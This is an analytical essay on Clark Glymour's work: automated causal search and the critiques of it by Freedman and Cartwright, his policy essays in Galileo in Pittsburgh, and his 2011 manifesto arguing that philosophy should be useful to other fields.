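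Glymour (2012), in *The Theory of Search Is the Economics of Discovery (part 1)*, uses the discovery of Uranus to challenge the view, often held by philosophers, that there can be no method for discovery, only for testing ideas once someone has had them. In 1781 William Herschel noticed an object that looked like a disc, and quickly ruled out an ordinary star by changing the magnification of his telescope. Because many people had discovered comets but nobody had discovered a planet, astronomers first tried to fit the path of a comet. When that failed, they tried a circular orbit, which needs little calculation, and finally an ellipse. They did the easiest tests first and tried likelier explanations before less likely ones. For Glymour, "Testing is a cog in the machine of search", and a computer can carry out a search of this kind.

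Glymour also concludes that if a search method is reliable, the fact that it found a hypothesis is evidence for that hypothesis. Many scientists would resist this. He went further in a 2016 talk, disputing the epidemiologist John Ioannidis's argument that findings are more likely to be true when researchers set out to confirm a hypothesis. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo quotes his answer in her post *Glymour at the PSA* (2016): "The anti-exploration argument has everything backwards". Glymour's reason, given in an online exchange with Mayo, is that many other models may pass the same test, and a researcher who never searches will not know about them. Mayo replied that a researcher who searches through subgroups may find an association that is not there.

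Both can be right, because Glymour does not defend every search. In *The Theory of Search Is the Economics of Discovery (part 2)*, Glymour (2012) lists what we should ask of a search. We need to know what it is meant to find and which errors matter most. We also want a proof that it reaches the truth with unlimited data under stated assumptions, and evidence of how it behaves with limited data, including where it fails. Hunting through subgroups until something turns up would do badly by these standards.

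Glymour's favourite success concerns *Spartina*, a grass that grows in the salt marshes of the Cape Fear estuary in North Carolina. *Rabbit Hunting* (Glymour 1999) describes a data set of only 45 observations, with 14 variables that might affect the grass's growth. Different regression techniques gave different answers, and the biologist who had collected the data believed that salt mattered. The search program picked out acidity as the only direct influence. Glymour's group then obtained the biologist's doctoral thesis, which reported a greenhouse experiment in which acidity affected growth, but salt and aeration made no difference when acidity was held fixed. The group had not known this result, so the test was fair. But the experiment varied only these three factors, so it can't confirm the program's conclusions about the rest of the 14.

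### Freedman and the missing successes

The statistician David Freedman examined the group's methods in *From Association to Causation via Regression* (1997). He shared their low opinion of regression as a way of finding causes but thought their programs were no better. He knew of no case in which regression or any more elaborate method had discovered causes, though he acknowledged that he might have missed some.

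Freedman objected that the arrows the programs find stand for causes only because users assume that the arrows in the true graph do. As he put it, "Causation has to do with empirical reality, not with mathematical proofs based on axioms". He was unimpressed by simulations for the same reason, since the programmer builds the assumptions into the data. In a large simulation that Glymour cites, standard search programs found the correct model in 11% to 13% of cases, while TETRAD returned a set of models that included the correct one more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that TETRAD searches better when its assumptions are true, but Freedman doubted that they are.

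Freedman's most technical objection concerns Faithfulness, the assumption that influences don't cancel exactly. Suppose the correlation between X and Y is 0.5, as is that between Y and Z, while the correlation between X and Z is 0.25. Since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, X and Z are independent once Y is held fixed. In a case he works through, where X and Y have no effect on each other, Faithfulness then implies that no hidden common cause is distorting the relation between Y and Z. If the correlation between X and Z is instead 0.25001, the independence is no longer exact, and a hidden cause could be responsible for the whole correlation between Y and Z. Researchers could not distinguish the two cases with a sample of any realistic size.

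The algebra also shows that such a hidden cause would have to be almost identical to Y, or have an influence that almost exactly cancels another one. Anyone who finds both possibilities far-fetched can go on trusting the program, but the data can't supply that judgment about how the world usually works. Glymour himself notes that the convergence proofs are not uniform, so Freedman was right that no sample size guarantees a small error in every case.

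Freedman also reran some of the group's examples. One was to work out which of seven tests counted towards the total score on a US military entrance exam. TETRAD had found the right three, and Freedman got the same three from an ordinary regression by discarding two tests with negligible weights and two with negative ones. Glymour points out that a test could legitimately have a negative weight. Freedman's shortcut depends on knowing that psychologists avoid this, so TETRAD reached the same answer with less information. But when Freedman used the program to produce the complete graph, it contained a loop from skill at mechanics through arithmetic, vocabulary and science and back to mechanics. For data on American women, the program's output showed race and religion as causes of the region where a person grew up.

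*Rabbit Hunting* lists five real cases in which independent knowledge confirmed the program's conclusions. Three are the marsh grass, the entrance exam and the NASA rocks. In the fourth, Swedish physicists used the program to identify which readings from a faulty satellite instrument they could trust, and roughly halved the instrument's errors. In the fifth, the program predicted that a university could reduce its dropout rate by admitting students with higher test scores. Carnegie Mellon changed its scholarships accordingly and its dropout rate fell, although other things may have changed as well.

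These cases show that search can find real causes, so Freedman's claim that there were no successes is wrong. They don't show how often search works, because Glymour chose them and gives no matching list of failures. Freedman preferred the kind of evidence that established the harm of smoking, where animal experiments, twin studies and surveys of many populations all agreed. The evidence against lead eventually came from a similar range of studies.

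### Cartwright and the imaginary factory

Nancy Cartwright disputed the assumptions themselves, and Glymour quotes her at length in his reply, *Rabbit Hunting*. One of her examples is a factory whose process for making a chemical works on only 80% of days. On those days it also releases a pollutant. The factory causes both the chemical and the pollutant, so according to the Causal Markov Condition the two should be independent once we know that the factory was running. They would then appear together on 64% of days (0.8 × 0.8), but they actually do so on 80%.

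Glymour replies that we should "consider where this factory is: nowhere". He regards the condition as a generalisation about the world, like the generalisation that rabbits have no opposable thumbs, which an imaginary rabbit with thumbs does not refute. He challenges readers to use light bulbs, household chemicals or a computer to build a system that breaks the condition, without feedback and with every cause taken into account. When such a system seems to break it, we normally conclude that we have left something out. In Cartwright's factory, for instance, the chemical and the pollutant would be independent again once we included a record of whether the process worked each day.

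This is a good defence of the condition for everyday objects. It is less reassuring for social data, because researchers there rarely know every cause. Glymour lists several ways to produce a false counterexample, such as leaving out a common cause, mixing different kinds of people together or selecting the sample badly. He says researchers should not wilfully ignore such mistakes. But they often can't tell that they have made them, and the program will then go wrong even if the condition is true.

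The other dispute was about a real experiment, in which officials in Texas and Georgia gave six months of payments to randomly chosen people leaving prison. The police rearrested them as often as people who got nothing. The project's leaders nevertheless concluded that the money reduced crime. They reasoned that it also discouraged people from working, and that the resulting unemployment led to enough crime to cancel out the reduction. Glymour and his colleagues thought it more likely that the payments had no effect. Cartwright replied that whether unemployment leads to crime is a factual question, and "there is no way to know short of looking".

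Glymour answers that if we expected hidden cancellations everywhere, no experiment could ever show that a treatment doesn't work. That is a strong reason to start from the simpler explanation. But Cartwright's demand was also reasonable, because nobody had recorded whether the people in the study found jobs, and those records would have tested the leaders' story directly. Faithfulness is therefore a reasonable starting assumption when there is nothing better to go on, but it is no reason to stop collecting data.

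### Causal search today

Glymour (2004), in *The automation of discovery*, called the automation of science a quiet revolution. The PC algorithm is now one of its older methods. Glymour and Ramsey describe it as one of many search methods and often not the best, and they accept that it can fail when one variable completely determines another. These methods have done worse on real data than in simulations. *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues, 2025) tested them on experiments that switch off individual genes. Existing methods coped poorly with data on that scale, and those that used the experimental interventions did no better than those that ignored them. *Causal chambers as a real-world physical testbed for AI methodology* (Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann, 2025) describes a wind tunnel and a light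 tunnel in which researchers know the true causes and can check a program's answers. Other researchers use language models to supply background knowledge. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, first released in 2023) reported that GPT-4 could usually distinguish cause from effect given only the names of two variables, although it had memorised part of the test. Such a model could supply a search program with the fact that drinking tea stains teeth, which the data from the town of tea drinkers leave open.

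## What philosophy should do: the policy essays, the reviews and the 2011 manifesto

In most of the essays in *Galileo in Pittsburgh*, Glymour takes a public argument about schools, food, climate or psychology and examines what the evidence can support. The essays are his own attempts at the policy-minded philosophy that his department at Carnegie Mellon encourages.

### Schools

Critics of Teach for America complain that its recruits, who get only a few weeks of training, do worse than certified teachers. Glymour disputes the critics' statistics, and also gives "four reasons" why pupils' ethnic and economic backgrounds are correlated with their results and "five things we can do about it", according to Ethos.

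That correlation matters because the programme sends its recruits to poor districts. Suppose that classes in poor schools average 40 marks on a test and classes in richer schools average 60, whoever teaches them. If four-fifths of the recruits work in poor schools and four-fifths of the other teachers work in richer ones, the recruits' classes will average 44 and the other teachers' classes will average 56. The recruits will look 12 marks worse even though both groups teach equally well.

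As in the lead study, a regression that relies on an imperfect measure of poverty would remove only part of this gap. A school also needs to know whom it would hire instead of the recruit, who may be a temporary substitute rather than an experienced teacher from the suburbs. These points weaken the case against the programme but don't show that it works. To show that, researchers would have to assign pupils at random to recruits and other teachers within the same schools.

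Glymour wants pupils to study the arguments for Intelligent Design in science classes and find out what is wrong with them. Many opponents of the doctrine want to keep it out of those classes, and in 2005 a federal judge in Pennsylvania stopped the Dover school district from presenting it as an alternative to evolution.

A teacher could, for example, use twenty coins to answer the popular argument that chance could never assemble anything as complicated as an eye. If pupils throw all twenty until every coin lands heads at once, they will need about a million throws on average. If they leave the heads on the table and rethrow only the tails, they will need about six rounds. Natural selection is more like the second procedure because it keeps helpful changes, although it has no target fixed in advance.

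Pupils would not need statistics to follow Darwin's side of the argument. In *bayes arrows*, a 2018 interview, Glymour told Marshall that neither Darwin's theory nor his case for it relied on probability. The main risks are that pupils will remember the fallacy but not the answer to it, and that a teacher who believes in Intelligent Design will use the lesson to promote it.

### Climate and food

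Glymour states and then rejects the nationalist argument on climate change. Some invented figures show how the argument can work. Suppose ten equal countries share the climate, and each can spend $100 billion on cutting emissions, which would prevent $300 billion of damage spread evenly across all ten. A country that acts alone pays $100 billion and saves itself $30 billion, so it would do better to spend the money on sea walls.

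Bert, the father-in-law in "Bert's Buick", reasons about immigration in a similar way. Ethos quotes him as opposing open borders because "We would equilibrate to overpopulated misery". He seems to mean that people would keep coming until life in America was no better than in the places they had left.

The invented figures also show a weakness in the nationalist argument. If all ten countries act, each pays $100 billion and saves $300 billion, so even a selfish country should want an agreement that everyone will keep. But self-interest gives a rich, cool country that expects little damage no reason to join, so anyone who wants it to act has to argue that harm to foreigners matters too. Glymour probably thinks it does, since Ethos describes him as a supporter of the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations targets for reducing poverty.

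Glymour is less sure about food. In a passage that Ethos quotes, he says that people who eat too much keep others from eating enough, but admits that the economics "seems a bit shaky". He is right to hesitate, because if Americans ate less, prices would fall and poorer people could buy more, but farmers would also grow less, so only part of what Americans gave up would reach anyone else. He also says that if agriculture has a moral duty to feed people, one solution to hunger is to rip out some vineyards.

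### Freud and hidden causes

Glymour had written about Freud long before this book. Philosophie.ch, a Swiss philosophy site, lists his 1993 paper "How Freud Left Science". When he places present-day psychology in a cave that Freud dug, he seems to be objecting to explanations that rely on hidden causes. Freud explained dreams and symptoms by wishes that nobody could observe. A psychologist who explains questionnaire answers by a hidden attitude has a similar difficulty, because many hidden causes could produce the same answers.

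This problem has occupied Glymour for most of his career. He told Sprenger that he no longer recommends his first major book, *Theory and Evidence* (1980), but still urges students to think about its question, which is how evidence can bear on things the data do not record.

He discusses an example in *Unpublished Reviews* (2018), a collection of his blog posts about other philosophers' papers. Hayley Clatterbuck had asked when scientists can say that an animal understands something. Her first idea was to look for an inner state that connects several signals with several responses:

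signals → inner state → responses

She saw that the inner state might be something other than understanding. Glymour thought she came close to a better idea, finding hidden features in one set of cases and using them to predict another set, but he complained that she didn't say how to find them. His student Biwei Huang had done something like this with brain scans. Huang estimated how strongly some brain regions influence others, found differences between autistic and other people in one laboratory's scans, and used those differences to classify people scanned by other laboratories. Glymour says that comparing correlations between regions does not predict as well. If a hidden cause helps to predict new cases, we have better reason to believe in it than if it only fits the old ones.

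Even a good method can fail when the data are bad. In 2008 Glymour and two of his children published a paper on whether violence on television makes viewers aggressive. He told Marshall that their data were not very good, and that the investigator who had collected much of the data they wanted would not share it. "Such people should not be allowed to publish", he said. Applied strictly, this rule would have counted against Needleman, who withheld his data from the lead industry.

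### What the reviewers thought

The most detailed review appeared in Ethos, which Singapore's Civil Service College publishes. The reviewer admired Glymour's "unflinching clarity" and his concern for improving people's lives, and thought he explained correlation, regression and Bayesian probability very concisely, but complained that the shorter essays stop too soon. The reviewer wanted more in "The Computer in the Classroom" about the consequences of social networks and search engines, and thought the dialogue with Bert ended without much of a resolution. The publisher says Glymour rejects the nationalist argument, which is compatible with the dialogue ending that way, since rejecting the argument doesn't settle what a country should do.

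Schulte, who sets up mathematical models for industry, sympathised with Glymour's campaign for better science and found the title essay fascinating. But he thought Glymour's asides gave the essays "the feel of a rant". Glymour calls Saudi Arabia a "vile nation", for instance, and says that martinets always come from the American South. Schulte objected that such remarks do not strengthen the argument, whether or not they are accurate.

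The *Ethos* reviewer had called the same essays dispassionate, so the two reviewers disagreed about tone, but both thought the essays needed more argument. Schulte added that readers who already share Glymour's opinions will find the book "self-validating". This is a serious criticism, because those readers have the least need for a book about how to settle quarrels.

Glymour's publisher quotes two other favourable reviews. Jo Marchant in *New Scientist* called the book "sharp and thought-provoking", and Kelly Ferjutz in the *Sacramento Book Review* found it witty and accessible to ordinary readers. The publisher also prints a jacket endorsement from Kevin Hoover of Duke University, who enjoyed watching Glymour "cut through the muddle" of policy debates. An endorsement of this kind is weaker evidence about the book than an independent review.

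### The case for useful philosophy

Glymour attacked academic philosophy in December 2011 in a manifesto on the blog Choice and Inference. According to Leiter Reports (2011), the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, a passing comment by Leiter apparently prompted it. Leiter had called the Carnegie Mellon department idiosyncratic as a philosophy department but very good at what it does. He found the manifesto clearly written but "curiously unselfconscious".

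Together with the 2018 interview, the manifesto gives an argument in four steps:

1. Philosophers have sometimes produced ideas and methods that other fields went on to use.
2. They did this mostly by building precise theories, and seldom by looking for definitions.
3. Most philosophy departments do not teach students the mathematics, statistics and programming that such work now requires.
4. A university that is short of money should therefore keep the philosophers whose work other fields use, and grants and citations help to identify them.

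For the first step, Glymour mentions Frank Ramsey, whose theory of rational choice still underlies much of economics, and Hilary Putnam, who helped found the mathematical theory of learning by computer. Glymour also credits Haim Gaifman with showing how to assign probabilities to sentences in a logical language rich enough for science, and he adds his own group's work on causal search.

The second step rests on a contrast between Plato and Aristotle. In the *Meno*, Plato tried to define virtue by proposing conditions and testing them against counterexamples, and Glymour told Marshall that we still don't have a definition. Aristotle produced a logic that nobody greatly improved on for about 2,300 years. Glymour calls the first approach Socratic and the second Euclidean. Euclid's geometry makes no use of a formal definition of a point, and Newton did not define "quantity of matter", but people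 could calculate with both theories, test them and eventually replace them with better ones. Glymour grants that Socratic philosophy can warn us against superficial definitions, but says it "has no comparable fruits".

Some of Glymour's examples are weak evidence about philosophers, since Newton, John von Neumann and David Hilbert were mainly mathematicians or physicists. The contrast is also less sharp than he makes it. In 1936 Alan Turing asked what people do when they calculate with pencil and paper, and his answer gave computer science its standard definition of computation. His work was useful because he turned an analysis of a concept into a mathematical theory, so it belongs on both sides of Glymour's division.

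Glymour is good at Socratic counterexamples. *Unpublished Reviews* criticises the philosopher Bas van Fraassen for writing that, once he has a graph of the deer population in Princeton, he sees no difference between a theory's fitting the graph and its fitting the population. Glymour imagines a scientist who makes the graph by counting hoof marks and dividing by four. One deer leaves far more than four marks, so a theory could fit this graph perfectly and be wrong about the deer. Van Fraassen could reply that he would reject such a graph before using it, but the example still shows, without any mathematics, why a scientist has to say where the data came from. Glymour objected to Cartwright's chemical factory because it was imaginary, however, and his deer example is imaginary too.

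About the third step, Glymour told Sprenger that most philosophy of science students learn a standard literature and then write "a book report with commentary, called a doctoral thesis". Their advisers warn them that proving something scientifically relevant could keep them from having a career. The manifesto compares philosophers who use only their intuitions to people with healthy legs who insist on walking on their fingertips.

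Glymour traces part of this to the philosophers of science who fled Europe around the Second World War. He told Marshall that they had little interest in methodology and took little part in new work in statistics and computing, and that they trained two generations of Americans. By the 1980s, computer scientists and statisticians were taking over the questions that had first attracted him to philosophy.

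Formal methods alone do not satisfy Glymour. He told Sprenger that European philosophers use them ingeniously, but mostly on questions with little bearing on science. He had asked how to use ranking theory, a formal theory of belief, to learn anything from noisy data. Franz Huber sent a sketch without an example, and Wolfgang Spohn, who invented the theory, said he had no idea.

A paper by Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jon Williamson came closer to what Glymour wants. Suppose a hidden yes-or-no factor is the only connection between two yes-or-no measurements. There are five unknowns: how common the factor is, and how often each measurement comes out "yes" with the factor and without it. The data provide only three independent numbers. If an outside event makes the factor more or less common and changes nothing else, a second round of data provides three more numbers but adds only one unknown. Romeijn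 and Williamson show that researchers can then use the six numbers to work out how the factor affects each measurement. In *Unpublished Reviews*, Glymour objects that they give no real example and that the result fails if one measurement influences the other, but he concludes that "they did something".

Glymour applies looser standards to himself than he applies to others. He mocks a paper on consciousness in the same journal issue and then writes, "I did not read the paper", although he had complained for years about critics who had not read *Causation, Prediction and Search*.

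### Grants, citations and shelter

Glymour imagines a university administrator who has to cut the budget and notices that the philosophers' writings are "tediously incestuous and of no influence except among themselves". The administrator would spare a department that brought in a million dollars a year, did work that several other subjects used, and taught the traditional subject well to undergraduates. Leiter summed this up as a demand that computer scientists take philosophers seriously, but his summary leaves out the teaching. According to his page at Carnegie Mellon University, Glymour taught mostly introductory undergraduate courses.

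A commenter on *philosophy that can be taken seriously by computer scientists*, who wrote a dissertation under Peter Spirtes and counts Glymour as a hero, thought the manifesto should have left out the passage about the administrator. John Hawthorne had just won a multi-million-dollar grant to study religious belief, and Alfred Mele had won one to work on free will. The commenter doubted that Glymour would rank either project with his colleagues' work. Glymour could answer that he also asks for outside use and good teaching. But then those two conditions would be what sets his colleagues' work apart, and the grant money would add little information about the philosophy.

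The commenter also found a conflict within the manifesto. Glymour says that philosophy departments should shelter thinkers who ask questions that scientists have overlooked, but those scientists are unlikely to give such thinkers grants. Glymour's own career illustrates this, since he started work on causal search when the experts he consulted had nothing to offer him. An administrator who judged the project in 1980 by its outside use would have closed it.

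Other philosophers opposed any further move towards grants. They argued that an application can take as long to write as a journal article, while most philosophers need little for their research except time. Funding committees also tend to include established researchers, who may prefer established topics, and finished work is easier to judge than a proposal. One suggestion was to give productive researchers money without making them apply for it. But a philosopher who lived on grants pointed out that they pay for jobs that would not otherwise exist. The critics have the better argument about grants as a measure of quality, because a grant is an input to research and is weak evidence of the quality of the result.

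Citations from other fields are better evidence of use. Leiter Reports' *Most cited living philosophers of science* (2025) ranks Glymour first, with 39,100 citations. The list covers only people with Google Scholar pages whose citations are mostly to work in philosophy of science, so its compiler evidently counts much of Glymour's work as philosophy. Glymour was gloomier in 2013, when he told Sprenger, "In the philosophical game, we have lost". He said that, as far as he knew, nobody from the University of Pittsburgh's department of history and philosophy of science had attended a workshop on causal discovery a quarter of a mile away.

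The manifesto's tone put off some natural allies. Several philosophers who use formal methods agreed that logic and probability are valuable, but thought Glymour had turned a difference of degree into a quarrel between two camps. He had suggested, for example, that universities could replace some humanities professors' posts with jobs sweeping floors. Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, was more sympathetic. He took Glymour to be saying that the logical positivists, who wanted philosophy to follow the model of science, had given the world computational logic and a better morality than Heidegger or Sartre did. The moral comparison is a weak argument for a method, because although Heidegger joined the Nazi party, Sartre opposed the German occupation of France, and Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic, wrote antisemitic passages in his diary.

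The objections about grants and tone apply only to the manifesto, because the book's argument doesn't depend on grants or on reforming philosophy departments. A different reply on *philosophy that can be taken seriously by computer scientists* is relevant to the book. It argued that people usually have to restate a problem in words, often several times, before anyone can put it into mathematics. *Galileo in Pittsburgh* is mostly work of this kind. Glymour explains in ordinary language what a regression can't show, and Ethos describes "Bert's Buick" as a modern Socratic dialogue. The book would win few grants, but it may help an official see what is wrong with a statistical argument, and Glymour would get little credit for that under the manifesto's tests.
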